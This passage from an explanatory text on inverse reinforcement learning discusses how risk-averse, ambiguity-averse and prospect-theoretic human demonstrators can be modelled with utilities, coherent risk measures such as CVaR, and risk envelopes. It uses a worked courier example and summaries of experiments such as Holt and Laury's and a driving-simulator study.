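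*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that the four axioms are enough to write utility as a sum of rewards if the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it. The reward is then the utility of the history with the new step minus its utility without it. If the reward may depend only on the latest step, the sum also needs a fifth axiom. Without discounting, this axiom requires that when two futures are equally likely and an extra step must precede one of them, the person does not care which future the step precedes.

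For example, suppose a worker has an even chance of earning $500 or $100 this week, and will receive a $100 bonus in only one of the two cases. If the bonus comes with the higher pay, the worker gets $600 or $100. If it comes with the lower pay, the worker gets $500 or $200. Both average $350, so a worker whose reward is the number of dollars earned is indifferent. A worker who is risk-averse about the week's total prefers the bonus with the lower pay, which violates the axiom.

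This distinction bears on a dispute about how much a single reward signal can represent. David Silver and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such a signal can represent "risk-seeking or risk-averse utilities". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues contest their view that one number is enough in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). Silver and colleagues are right if the reward can depend on the whole past, but a reward tied to single steps generally cannot represent such utilities.

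There is an exception when each state can be reached by only one path, so that the past can be inferred from the state. The reward for each step can then equal the change that step makes in any chosen utility function of the total so far. Skalse and Abate object that whoever writes such a reward must know the environment in detail, and that the same reward would lead to different behaviour in another environment. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who use a similar extra axiom, warn users of IRL that a reward function may not capture a person's preferences adequately unless those preferences satisfy the axioms.

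### Environments without chance

If the result of every action is certain, assuming that an optimal demonstrator is risk neutral does no harm. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for any demonstrator who maximises an increasing utility of the total return, because the plan with the highest return also has the highest utility, however curved the utility is.

With a noisy demonstrator, curvature still matters a little, because the Boltzmann formula depends on the size of the utility gap between options. Under a square-root utility, returns of 100 and 81 differ by 1 in utility, while returns of 19 and 0 differ by about 4.4. The demonstrator therefore makes far fewer mistakes in the second choice, although the returns differ by 19 in both. In each case, they still choose the better option more often than the worse one.

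Chance also includes whatever the demonstrator does not know. A driver who does not know whether a bridge is open faces a gamble, even if the council closed it a week ago.

### A courier with two roads

A courier makes the same delivery every day and can take either of two roads. The motorway always takes 30 minutes. A shortcut takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 90 minutes with probability 0.1, which is 27 minutes on average. The courier dislikes every extra minute equally, but gives the worst case a little extra weight:

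cost of a road = 0.908 × average time + 0.092 × longest possible time.

The motorway counts as 30 minutes and the shortcut as 32.8. The courier chooses noisily, following the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.5 per minute, so with a gap of 2.8 minutes they take the motorway on 80 per cent of trips.

An observer who records many trips knows β and the travel times, but assumes that the courier is risk neutral. Under this model, a courier who cared only about keeping trips short would take the shortcut on 82 per cent of trips, because it is three minutes faster on average. If time is the only thing in the reward function, the observer can explain the actual choices only by giving each extra minute a positive value of 0.92, as if the courier preferred longer trips.

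To avoid this absurd result, the observer fixes the cost of a minute at 1 and adds a feature to the reward function, a penalty L for any trip of more than 60 minutes. The expected cost of the shortcut is now 27 + 0.1L. Four motorway trips for every shortcut trip require

0.5 × (27 + 0.1L − 30) = log 4,

which gives L ≈ 58. The observer concludes that the courier minds a trip of over an hour as much as 58 extra minutes of driving.

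The new model reproduces the 80 per cent exactly, and it is plausible because couriers often have deadlines. A risk-neutral courier who really did lose a customer after 60 minutes would make exactly the same choices.

Now suppose both roads close, and the courier has to choose between a free road that always takes 65 minutes and a toll road that always takes 59. The courier minds the toll as much as 10 minutes of driving.

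| Road | Minutes | Toll, in minutes | Cost to the courier | Cost under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Shortcut | 20 or 90 | 0 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Free road | 65 | 0 | 65 | 123 |
| Toll road | 59 | 10 | 69 | 69 |

Neither new road is uncertain, so the extra weight on the worst case has no effect. The courier prefers the free road by 4 minutes and takes it 88 per cent of the time, but under the learned reward the toll road is better by 54 minutes. A navigation system that used this reward would take the toll road every time and pay any toll worth up to nearly 64 minutes to save 6.

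The observer has mistaken an attitude to risk for a dislike of long trips. Both explanations fit equally well on the first two roads, but a dislike of long trips also affects choices between outcomes that involve no risk. The square-root reward had the same fault, since it implied that someone would pay to receive their money in two parts.

The courier's rule is deliberately crude, because it gives a jam the same weight however rare the jam is. Even if a jam happened only once in a million trips, the courier would still treat the shortcut as taking 26.4 minutes. No probability of a jam would make the courier indifferent between the shortcut and a certain 23 minutes, so the courier's preferences violate the continuity axiom.

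### How people choose between small gambles

Some economists have argued that people should be roughly risk neutral when only a few dollars are at stake. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested this with 212 people, mostly students, at three American universities. Each person made ten choices between a safer option A, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier option B, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. In each choice, both options had the same chance of paying the higher prize, and this chance rose from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the last. The experimenters then picked one of the ten choices at random and paid out the result.

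A person who is risk neutral about money picks A, the safer option, in the first four choices and B in the other six. Only 26 per cent of people made exactly four safe choices. About two thirds made more, and 8 per cent made fewer.

Noise does not explain this pattern. In the fifth choice, B was worth 18 cents more than A on average, yet about two thirds of people chose A. A Boltzmann chooser who is risk neutral about money never chooses the worse option more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

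Holt and Laury also multiplied all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. These larger prizes were sometimes hypothetical and sometimes paid in cash. The table gives the average number of safe choices people made. A risk-neutral person would make 4.

| Scale of the high prizes | People | Low prizes, before | High prizes, hypothetical | High prizes, in cash | Low prizes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 175 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
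| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 | 5.5 |

In the first row, 118 people made the hypothetical choices and 150 made the choices for cash. People became much more cautious when the large prizes were real, but not when they were imaginary. At the highest stakes, 6 of the 18 people refused B until its top prize of $346.50 was certain. Almost everyone had made the low-stakes choices first, and Holt and Laury later collected new data to rule out an order effect. Even without those data, order does not seem to have been the main cause, because people went back to nearly their original number of safe choices in the last column.

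These results show that most of the participants were not risk neutral about money, but they do not rule out that the same people were risk neutral about some curved reward. Holt and Laury found one utility curve, of a rather particular shape, that closely fitted the average choices at all four levels of payoff once some noise was added. A simpler curve that fitted the small prizes predicted nine safe choices at 20 times the stakes, when people made six. This is an instance of Matthew Rabin's point that explaining caution over small sums by curvature can imply absurd caution over large ones. The experiment therefore counts most directly against a learner whose reward is proportional to money or, by analogy, to minutes.

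Other people depart from risk neutrality in the opposite direction. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran three surveys with real payments on representative samples of the US population, 3,000 people in all. They estimate that about half of the population would accept gambles that lose money on average. An even chance of winning $8 or losing $10 is such a gamble, and a risk-neutral person would refuse it. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70 to 90 per cent of participants were *loss averse*, meaning that they gave losses more weight than equal gains. Chapman and colleagues found that loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which is consistent with the higher rates in student samples.

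People differ so much in their attitudes to risk that a different model of the average person would not solve the problem. *Risk preferences in the small for a large population* describes an experiment in which 1,422 Dutch respondents chose between small gambles for real money. Their social and demographic characteristics were related to their attitudes to risk, but mattered much less than differences between individuals that the researchers could not observe.

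### Reasons to keep the assumption

A wrong reward does no harm if the aim is only to predict which of the original two roads the courier will take. Assuming risk neutrality also leaves fewer unknowns to estimate. The observer has only one number from the courier's record, 80 per cent, and can explain it with a penalty for long trips, extra weight on the worst case, or many combinations of the two. If the observer added risk attitude to the model without adding data, the result would be a range of possible answers instead of a single wrong one.

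Planning is also much easier for a risk-neutral agent, because an algorithm needs only one value for each state, as in the bicycle example. If the agent is not risk neutral, its best action may depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the agent dislikes variance enough, its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A rule based only on the current state can't do this unless the state includes the first result.

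The obvious remedy is to add the running total to the state. Lazzati and Metelli warn that the number of states can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, although they regard planning with such utilities as tractable in practice. The extra computation matters more in IRL than in ordinary planning, because many IRL algorithms solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward.

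The argument from small stakes is stronger when choices repeat. Over 100 trips, the shortcut takes longer in total than the motorway only if there are at least 15 jams, which has a probability of about 7 per cent. A courier who cares only about total hours on the road therefore has good reason to be nearly risk neutral on each trip. This doesn't show that couriers actually choose that way, and Holt and Laury caution against assuming neutrality even for low stakes. Averaging over many trips also doesn't help when a single bad outcome is severe. In a driving simulator, Singh and colleagues found that a risk-sensitive model described people better than a risk-neutral one, especially when a collision was possible.

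## Risk-averse demonstrators: utilities of total reward and risk measures

Researchers who drop the assumption of risk neutrality usually replace it in one of two ways. Some apply a curved utility function to the total return, so that doubling the return less than doubles its utility. Others leave the returns as they are but give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Either model can explain a courier who prefers a route that always takes 30 minutes to a risky one that averages 27, but the two make different predictions about other choices the courier might face.

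### A utility of the total return

Lazzati and Metelli assume that the demonstrator chooses the policy π with the highest value of

E[U(G) | π],

where G is the total reward over a fixed number of steps and U is an increasing function. The reward describes the task, and the shape of U describes the attitude to risk. If U is linear, the demonstrator is risk neutral. If U is concave, each extra unit of return adds less utility than the one before, and the demonstrator prefers a certain return to a gamble with the same average. A convex U has the opposite effect. With U(G) = √G, an even chance of 0 or 100 is only as good as a certain 25, while with U(G) = G² it is as good as a certain 71.

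A popular choice is the exponential utility, U(G) = −exp(−λG), where a larger λ means more caution. Someone who applies it to costs ranks options by

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × cost)].

With λ = 0.0187 per minute, the courier's shortcut counts as 32.8 minutes, as it did under the courier's own rule. Exponential utility is convenient because exp(−λ(a + G)) equals exp(−λa) × exp(−λG). The amount a that the demonstrator has already earned therefore multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor and never affects the choice.

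Lazzati and Metelli think most people's attitude to risk depends on how much they have already earned. In their example, someone chooses between a guaranteed €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, but to gamble if they already have €1,000. A square-root utility produces this pattern, which economists call decreasing risk aversion. If the gamble has a 40 per cent chance of paying €150, a person with nothing gets a utility of 7.07 from the guaranteed €50 and an expected utility of 4.90 from the gamble. With €1,000 already earned, the figures are 32.40 and 32.54, so the same person gambles.

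The person's best action therefore depends on the total earned so far, so the planner must add this total to the state. It then sets the reward to zero at every step except the last, when the reward is U of the final total. This makes the problem an ordinary one of maximising expected total reward. To keep the number of possible totals from growing too large, Lazzati and Metelli round each reward to the nearest point on a grid.

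### What choices reveal about the utility

Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and try to infer U, a problem they call *utility learning*. One environment usually leaves much of U undetermined. If someone with an empty wallet takes the certain €50, the observer learns only that U(50) is at least 0.4 × U(150). This rules out a linear U, for which U(50) is a third of U(150). It still allows a square root, a curve that is almost flat above €50, or one that bends upwards beyond €150, which would make the person risk-seeking for large sums.

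This ambiguity can lead to poor policies. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can explain the same behaviour perfectly yet share no optimal policy once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal under one utility can be far from optimal under the other.

Watching the person in several environments narrows the range. If an observer varies the chance of winning €150 and finds that the person switches to the gamble at 55 per cent, then U(50) must be 0.55 × U(150). Repeating this with other sums gives more points on the curve. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the optimal policies for every possible set of rewards and transition probabilities determine U completely, provided there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. Nobody could collect that much data, and the theorem does not establish how many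 environments are enough for a good approximation.

Both algorithms measure how badly a candidate U explains the behaviour. For each environment, they compute the highest achievable expected utility under U and subtract what the demonstrator's policy achieves, then add up these gaps. A total of zero means the demonstrator acted optimally under U.

- CATY-UL takes a candidate U and accepts it if the total gap is below a chosen threshold.
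- TRACTOR-UL searches for a good U. It finds the best policy for its current guess and compares that policy's returns with the demonstrator's. It then raises U at returns that the demonstrator obtains more often and lowers it at returns that the computed policy obtains more often. After each change, it adjusts the curve so that U never decreases or rises too steeply.

With enough data, CATY-UL very probably classifies every candidate correctly except those close to the threshold, and TRACTOR-UL very probably ends with a small gap.

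### Fifteen people and a five-step game

Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a game with four levels and five moves. Players start on the second level. On each move they can stay put and earn the level's standard pay, which is €0, €30, €100 or €500. They can also give up that pay for a one-in-three chance of moving up, or earn double with a one-in-five risk of dropping down. Staying on the second level for all five moves earns €150. The participants said what they would do in 33 situations that varied by level, move number and money earned so far.

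Ten of the 15 participants gave answers that depended on the money earned so far. A model in which choices depend only on the current level and move number cannot explain this, although some of the variation may be inconsistency across 33 similar questions.

The researchers then tested four utilities on each person's answers. For each utility, they calculated what share of the highest possible expected utility the person would lose by playing as described in those answers. A lower share means a better fit.

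| Utility | Average share lost |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk averse) | 13% |
| Each person's own curve, from separate questions | 22% |
| Linear (risk neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk seeking) | 45% |

Lazzati and Metelli conclude that the risk-averse curve describes people better than the risk-neutral one. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a concave curve shrinks every loss. Suppose someone could have had a guaranteed sum but received a guaranteed 28 per cent less. Without any risk, they would lose 28 per cent of their utility under the linear curve, 15 per cent under the square root and 48 per cent under the square. These figures are very close to those in the table, so much of the difference may come from the measure.

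The personal curves came from questions about single gambles. For each of eight certain sums between €10 and €2,000, participants stated what chance of winning €5,000 would be as good. The square root, a standard formula, scored better than the personal curve at predicting play for 12 of the 15 participants. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot carry an attitude to single gambles over to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this small game. Two participants fitted all four utilities almost perfectly, so their attitude to risk could not be inferred from their answers.

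### Rabin's objection

Rabin's point about caution over small and large sums comes from his calibration theorem, published in 2000. Singh and colleagues cite it as one drawback of explaining caution by a curved utility function.

Suppose that a person would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor they were. The $110 above their current wealth must then be worth no more to them than the $100 below it. With a concave utility, it follows that a dollar at the top of this range is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. The two are $210 apart, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least one eleventh for every $210 of wealth. If a dollar today has a value of 1, then all the money in the world is worth at most

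210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310.

As wealth falls, each dollar becomes more valuable at the same rate, and losing $1,700 lowers the person's utility by more than 2,400 units. They must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,700 or winning $1 billion. Hardly anyone who turned down the first gamble would turn down this one.

People with very different levels of wealth commonly refuse the small gamble. A defender of expected utility can reply that each of them would accept it at some other level of wealth, as someone with savings of $20,000 might after an inheritance. But it would be a strange coincidence if each person's utility curve bent sharply at their current wealth.

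Another reply is that people apply U to the gains and losses in the current task instead of to everything they own. Lazzati and Metelli's model works this way, because the return starts at zero each time. Turning down one small gamble then reveals only the shape of U near zero. However, the modeller has to decide where a task begins and ends, and this choice affects the predicted behaviour. A courier who applies a concave utility to each trip may avoid the shortcut every day, but would take it much more often if the utility applied to the year's total.

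A model of risk aversion can also do without curved utilities. Suppose a person values a gamble at 95 per cent of its average plus 5 per cent of its worst outcome. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 is then worth −$0.25, so they refuse it at any level of wealth. But an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1,200 is worth $45, so they accept it. Rabin's argument does not apply to this person, because the extra weight on the worst outcome does not make large winnings worthless.

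### Coherent risk measures

The rule in the last example belongs to a family that Philippe Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999. A risk measure ρ, which turns an uncertain cost into one number, is *coherent* if it meets four conditions:

- *Monotonicity.* If one cost is never higher than another, whatever happens, its risk is not higher either.
- *Translation invariance.* Adding a certain cost of 10 raises the risk by exactly 10.
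- *Positive homogeneity.* Doubling every possible cost doubles the risk.
- *Subadditivity.* The risk of two costs taken together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so spreading one's bets never hurts.

Singh and colleagues model demonstrators with such measures. The conditions came from work on how financial risk should be assessed, and people do not always meet them. Translation invariance implies that the money people already have does not affect their choices, but ten of Lazzati and Metelli's participants said it would affect theirs. Positive homogeneity implies that people are no more cautious when the stakes are 90 times as high, although they may make fewer careless mistakes. In Holt and Laury's experiment, people became much more cautious as the real prizes grew. A utility function can represent both effects, so neither family is simply more realistic.

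The best-known coherent measure apart from the ordinary average is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

The courier's shortcut takes 90 minutes with probability 0.1 and 20 minutes otherwise. If α is 0.1 or less, the worst fraction contains only jams and CVaR is 90. If α is larger, it contains all the jams and some of the good days, which gives

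CVaR = (0.1 × 90 + (α − 0.1) × 20) / α = 20 + 7/α.

| α | The shortcut counts as | Preferred road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 minutes | shortcut |
| 0.8 | 28.75 minutes | shortcut |
| 0.7 | 30 minutes | neither |
| 0.547 | 32.8 minutes | motorway |
| 0.35 | 40 minutes | motorway |
| 0.1 or less | 90 minutes | motorway |

The courier prefers the motorway whenever α is below 0.7. An observer who uses this model and knows that the motorway's advantage is 2.8 minutes will estimate α at 0.547. This observer also avoids the risk-neutral observer's mistake. When both roads have fixed travel times, CVaR equals the travel time, so the observer correctly predicts that the courier will not pay a large toll to save six minutes.

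The observer may still have the wrong measure. Under the courier's actual rule, which is also coherent, the shortcut counts as 26.4 minutes even when jams are extremely rare, whereas under CVaR it would then count as almost exactly 20. The observer cannot tell which measure is right from choices between the two original roads.

### Caution as a worst-case average

Artzner and colleagues also proved a theorem that gives every coherent measure the same form. When there are finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when there is a closed, convex set P of probability distributions such that

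ρ(Z) = max over q in P of Σᵢ qᵢ Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the cost of outcome i. The demonstrator behaves as if they considered every distribution in P, calculated the average cost under each and took the worst. Singh and colleagues call P the *risk envelope*. If it contains only the true distribution, the demonstrator is risk neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, only the worst outcome matters.

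For CVaR, the envelope contains every distribution that raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. With α = 0.547, the courier acts as if the chance of a jam might be as high as 18.3 per cent instead of 10. At 18.3 per cent, the expected time is 20 + 0.183 × 70 = 32.8 minutes.

An envelope can also represent someone who does not know the probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. When drawing a red ball wins $10, most people prefer to draw from the first urn. When black wins instead, most still prefer the first urn. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, because choosing the first urn when red wins implies a belief that fewer than half of the second urn's balls are red, and choosing it when black wins implies a belief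 that fewer than half are black. A different utility for the $10 does not explain the choices either, since the prize is always the same.

An envelope resolves the contradiction. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in the second urn could be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and judges each bet by its worst case. A bet on either colour is then worth $4 with the second urn and $5 with the first. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a range of 0 to 100 per cent, which makes a bet on the second urn worth nothing, but a much smaller range is enough to remove the contradiction.

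Economists call a dislike of unknown probabilities *ambiguity aversion*. The same envelope can represent both ambiguity aversion and aversion to known risks, so an observer can predict behaviour without knowing which one causes it. A courier who dislikes risk and knows that jams happen 10 per cent of the time may have the same envelope as one who doesn't know how often they happen. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because accurate traffic statistics might persuade the second courier to take the shortcut but would not change the first one's mind.

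### How observed choices shrink the envelope

Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues introduced a method for recovering the envelope in 2017, and Singh and colleagues extended it. The basic version assumes that the observer knows the demonstrator's costs and sees a series of separate decisions, each with an adjustable action such as a speed or a braking force. It works as follows:

1. Start with every possible probability distribution over the outcomes.
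2. Observe an action. If it was the best one, there must be some distribution in the envelope, or a blend of several, under which no small change to the action would lower the average cost.
3. Among all the distributions that meet this condition, find the one under which the action has the highest average cost. Call that cost τ′.
4. The demonstrator's own worst-case average cannot be higher than τ′. Remove every distribution under which the action would cost more than that on average.
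5. Repeat with the next observation.

For example, suppose the courier must take the shortcut and choose how much extra time to allow. A jam adds 70 minutes, and the courier's cost is the square of the difference between the time allowed and the actual delay. If the chance of a jam is q, the best allowance is 70q minutes. A risk-neutral courier who knows that q is 0.1 would allow 7 minutes, but the observer sees the courier allow 14. Only q = 0.2 makes 14 the best allowance, and the average cost is then 784. A higher q would make the average cost of that allowance higher, so the observer removes every value above 0.2.

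This observation doesn't reveal the lower end of the envelope, because the courier has no reason to worry that jams are rarer than expected. To find the lower end, the observer needs a situation in which a jam benefits the courier. With three or more outcomes, several distributions usually satisfy the condition in step 2, so a single observation rarely locates even one edge exactly.

The remaining set always contains the true envelope. Singh and colleagues prove that, under fairly strict conditions on the costs, observations from enough different states eventually allow perfect prediction of the demonstrator's actions. In a simulation with three outcomes, the estimated set came close to the true one after about 20 observations.

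The method fails when a demonstrator plans several moves ahead. A driver prepares a different response to each thing the car in front might do, but the observer sees only the response to what it actually does. For such cases, Singh and colleagues fix the directions of the cuts in advance, then choose their depths, together with the weights in the cost function, to make the observed behaviour as probable as possible. The probabilities come from a Boltzmann-type formula in which the risk measure replaces the average cost. This version does not guarantee that the estimated set contains the true one.

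### Ten people in a driving simulator

Singh and colleagues tested the multi-step version on ten people who drove a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants had to follow an erratic driver as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly kept going, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres and the interval, but not the probabilities.

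Each person drove for about a minute to get used to the simulator, a minute for training data and a minute for test data. For each 1.5-second stretch of the test, the researchers compared the person's driving with the predictions of a risk-neutral model and a risk-sensitive model. Both models used the same six cost features, such as the distance between the cars and sudden changes in acceleration, and looked two manoeuvres ahead. The risk-neutral model used the true probabilities, while the risk-sensitive model learned an envelope for each person.

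The table gives the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced the average prediction error for each participant.

| Participant | Distance to leader | Relative speed | Sideways position | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 | 13.7 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
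| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 | 22.5 |
| Mean | 10.6 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

The risk-sensitive model improved predictions the most for Participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leader and often braked in advance. The two models learned very similar cost weights for this driver, so the improvement came mainly from the envelope. When the cars were less than four lengths apart, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the driver would close the gap further. The risk-neutral model did better on a few occasions, mostly when the cars were five or six lengths apart and a collision was unlikely. The two models predicted distance and speed about equally well for Participant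 4, who followed at about three car lengths and had an envelope with no marked bias.

A more flexible model always fits its training data at least as well, but these figures come from a separate test run, where flexibility alone does not guarantee an improvement. The study still has weaknesses as evidence about risk. Participants had to guess the probabilities from a few dozen manoeuvres, and some probably guessed wrong. The envelope for participant 2 put the chance of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, when the true figure was 0.3. A CVaR envelope always includes the true probabilities, so this one seems to reflect, at least partly, a mistaken belief about them. The study did not test a risk-neutral model that used each driver's own estimate of the probabilities, which would have been a useful comparison.

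The sideways predictions raise a similar doubt. Singh and colleagues say that the danger came mainly from the leader speeding up and slowing down, and they regard the two models as comparable at predicting sideways movement, where the errors were less than half a metre. However, the risk-sensitive model reduced the sideways errors by almost as large a percentage as the other errors. Some of its advantage may therefore have little to do with caution about collisions.

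The sample was also small, nobody was in real danger, and the leading car did not respond to what the participants did, whereas drivers on a real road respond to one another.

### Choosing informative situations

Some demonstrations do not shrink the envelope because earlier ones have already ruled out the same distributions. Chen and colleagues report that for one participant in Majumdar's earlier driving game, the estimated envelope still contained almost every possible distribution.

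To address this, Chen and colleagues let the robot influence the situations the demonstrator faces. Each observed action cuts the envelope in a direction that depends on the costs of the possible outcomes. The robot simulates many possible responses to each of its manoeuvres and favours manoeuvres whose responses would cut in directions unlike the earlier ones. In one simulated run, the observation that followed a manoeuvre chosen this way removed a region that an ordinary run had not cut into after 47 steps. Across their experiments, they found faster and more consistent convergence. The approach suits a robot whose own movements are the main source of uncertainty for the person it works with, but not an observer who can only watch.

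It is more direct to ask people questions. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask a person to choose repeatedly between two portfolios with known distributions of losses. Their *distortion riskmetrics* use a function h to change the probability that a cost exceeds each level. For the courier's shortcut, the result is

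20 + 70 × h(0.1).

If h(t) = t, this equals the average, 27 minutes. If h(t) is the smaller of t/α and 1, it is CVaR. Other choices of h give measures that are not coherent. Some measure only the spread of outcomes, so a person who minimised one would prefer a certain two hours to the shortcut. Cumulative prospect theory also distorts probabilities, but it treats gains and losses differently.

The algorithm starts by giving each candidate measure the same probability. It usually picks the question that best separates the two leading candidates. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every candidate that agrees with the answer by 0.55 and the others by 0.45. These mild updates allow for people who sometimes choose against their own preferences.

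Liu and colleagues prove that if the true measure is on the list and the person chooses according to it more than half the time, by some fixed margin, the probability of the true measure approaches 1 exponentially fast. But the bound is extremely loose. With the 19 candidates and the settings in their simulations, it becomes informative only after more than a hundred billion questions, even for a person who follows the measure 90 per cent of the time. In the simulations, the algorithm could usually identify an agent's measure within about 100 questions, even if the agent followed it only 60 per cent of the time.

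When the true measure was not on the list, the algorithm chose a similar one. For an agent who cared about the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, it chose the measure for the worst 10 per cent. But it gave the chosen measure a probability close to 1, so a user would have no warning that the answer was wrong. The tests used only simulated agents, and a real person might not follow any fixed measure through 100 questions about portfolios.

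### Cautious demonstrators and cautious learners

After identifying a person's risk measure, Liu and colleagues train a separate algorithm to make investments that score well on it. This algorithm is risk averse because the investor is. A system can also be risk averse when its user is not. A delivery company might set its navigation system to minimise CVaR with α = 0.5 because late parcels lead to complaints. The system would count the shortcut as 34 minutes and choose the motorway, even for a risk-neutral courier who would prefer the shortcut. Its choice would therefore not be evidence of the courier's attitude to risk.

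Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a risk-averse learner to infer how variable the demonstrator's rewards are. Standard IRL gives each state and action a single reward, while their method learns a distribution of rewards for each. It compares the full distributions of the demonstrator's and the learner's returns, not just their averages. They fix the learner's risk measure in advance, using CVaR for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes in most experiments.

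They first tested the method on a small grid with two goals, one with a reliable reward and one with a variable reward. A simulated risk-averse agent went to the reliable goal in 9 of 10 demonstrations. From these, the method recovered high average rewards at both goals and a high variance at the variable one. A Bayesian method that matched only average returns did not detect the variance. The inference depends on assuming that the demonstrator is risk averse, because a risk-neutral agent who found the variable goal slightly less rewarding on average might also avoid it most of the time.

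In simulated robot control, Wu and colleagues trained expert agents to be risk averse and added occasional large penalties for unsafe movements. In a running task, the experts scored 3,540 on average and the learner 3,469. A program that copied the experts' actions scored 2,828, and a method that assumed risk neutrality scored 1,259. The choice of risk measure mattered little as long as it was not too far from the experts' own. These results show that a cautious learner can imitate a cautious demonstrator whose attitude to risk is roughly known. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

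A cautious learner can also count the demonstrator's caution twice. The risk-neutral observer explained the courier's choices with a 58-minute penalty for any trip over an hour, which already makes the shortcut count as 32.8 minutes on average. If a navigation system adopts this reward and plans with CVaR at α = 0.547 to respect the courier's dislike of risk, a jam counts as 148 minutes and the shortcut as 43.4. The system would then accept a 43-minute detour to avoid the shortcut, which the courier considers no worse than a trip that always takes 33 minutes.

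## Prospect-theoretic demonstrators: reference points, losses and distorted probabilities

Expected utility theory allows a utility function of any shape, but it always multiplies the utility of each outcome by its true probability. In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices in which many people break this rule.

| Choice | Option | Prizes |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | $1 million for certain |
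| First | B | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second | C | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| Second | D | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people choose A and D. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, someone who prefers A to B must have

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m),

which simplifies to 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m). But someone who prefers D to C must have 0.10 u($5m) > 0.11 u($1m). No utility function satisfies both conditions, so an IRL algorithm that assumes expected utility has to treat at least one of the choices as a mistake.

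*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports the same pattern among 156 money managers, who chose between prospects that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68 per cent preferred a certain $25,000 to a prospect that might pay $75,000 but might also pay nothing. The second problem removed a chance of $25,000 that both options had shared, and 77 per cent now preferred the prospect that might pay $75,000. Just over half of the managers made both these choices.

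Someone who values a gamble at 70 per cent of its average plus 30 per cent of its worst outcome, which is a coherent risk measure, would also choose A and D. But this person would never pay more for a lottery ticket than its average prize, and many people do.

### Gains, losses and decision weights

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed a descriptive alternative to expected utility, and in 1992 they revised it as *cumulative prospect theory* (CPT). In CPT, people compare each outcome with a *reference point*, such as what they have now or what they expected to get. Anything better is a gain and anything worse is a loss. With the 1992 estimates, the value of a gain or loss x is

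v(x) = x^0.88 for gains,

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

The exponent of 0.88 means that people are less sensitive to changes far from the reference point. Doubling a gain or loss from $100 to $200 makes it only 1.84 times as good or bad. This tends to make people cautious about gains and willing to take risks to avoid losses. The factor of 2.25, usually written λ, measures loss aversion.

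People also distort probabilities. The weighting function is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

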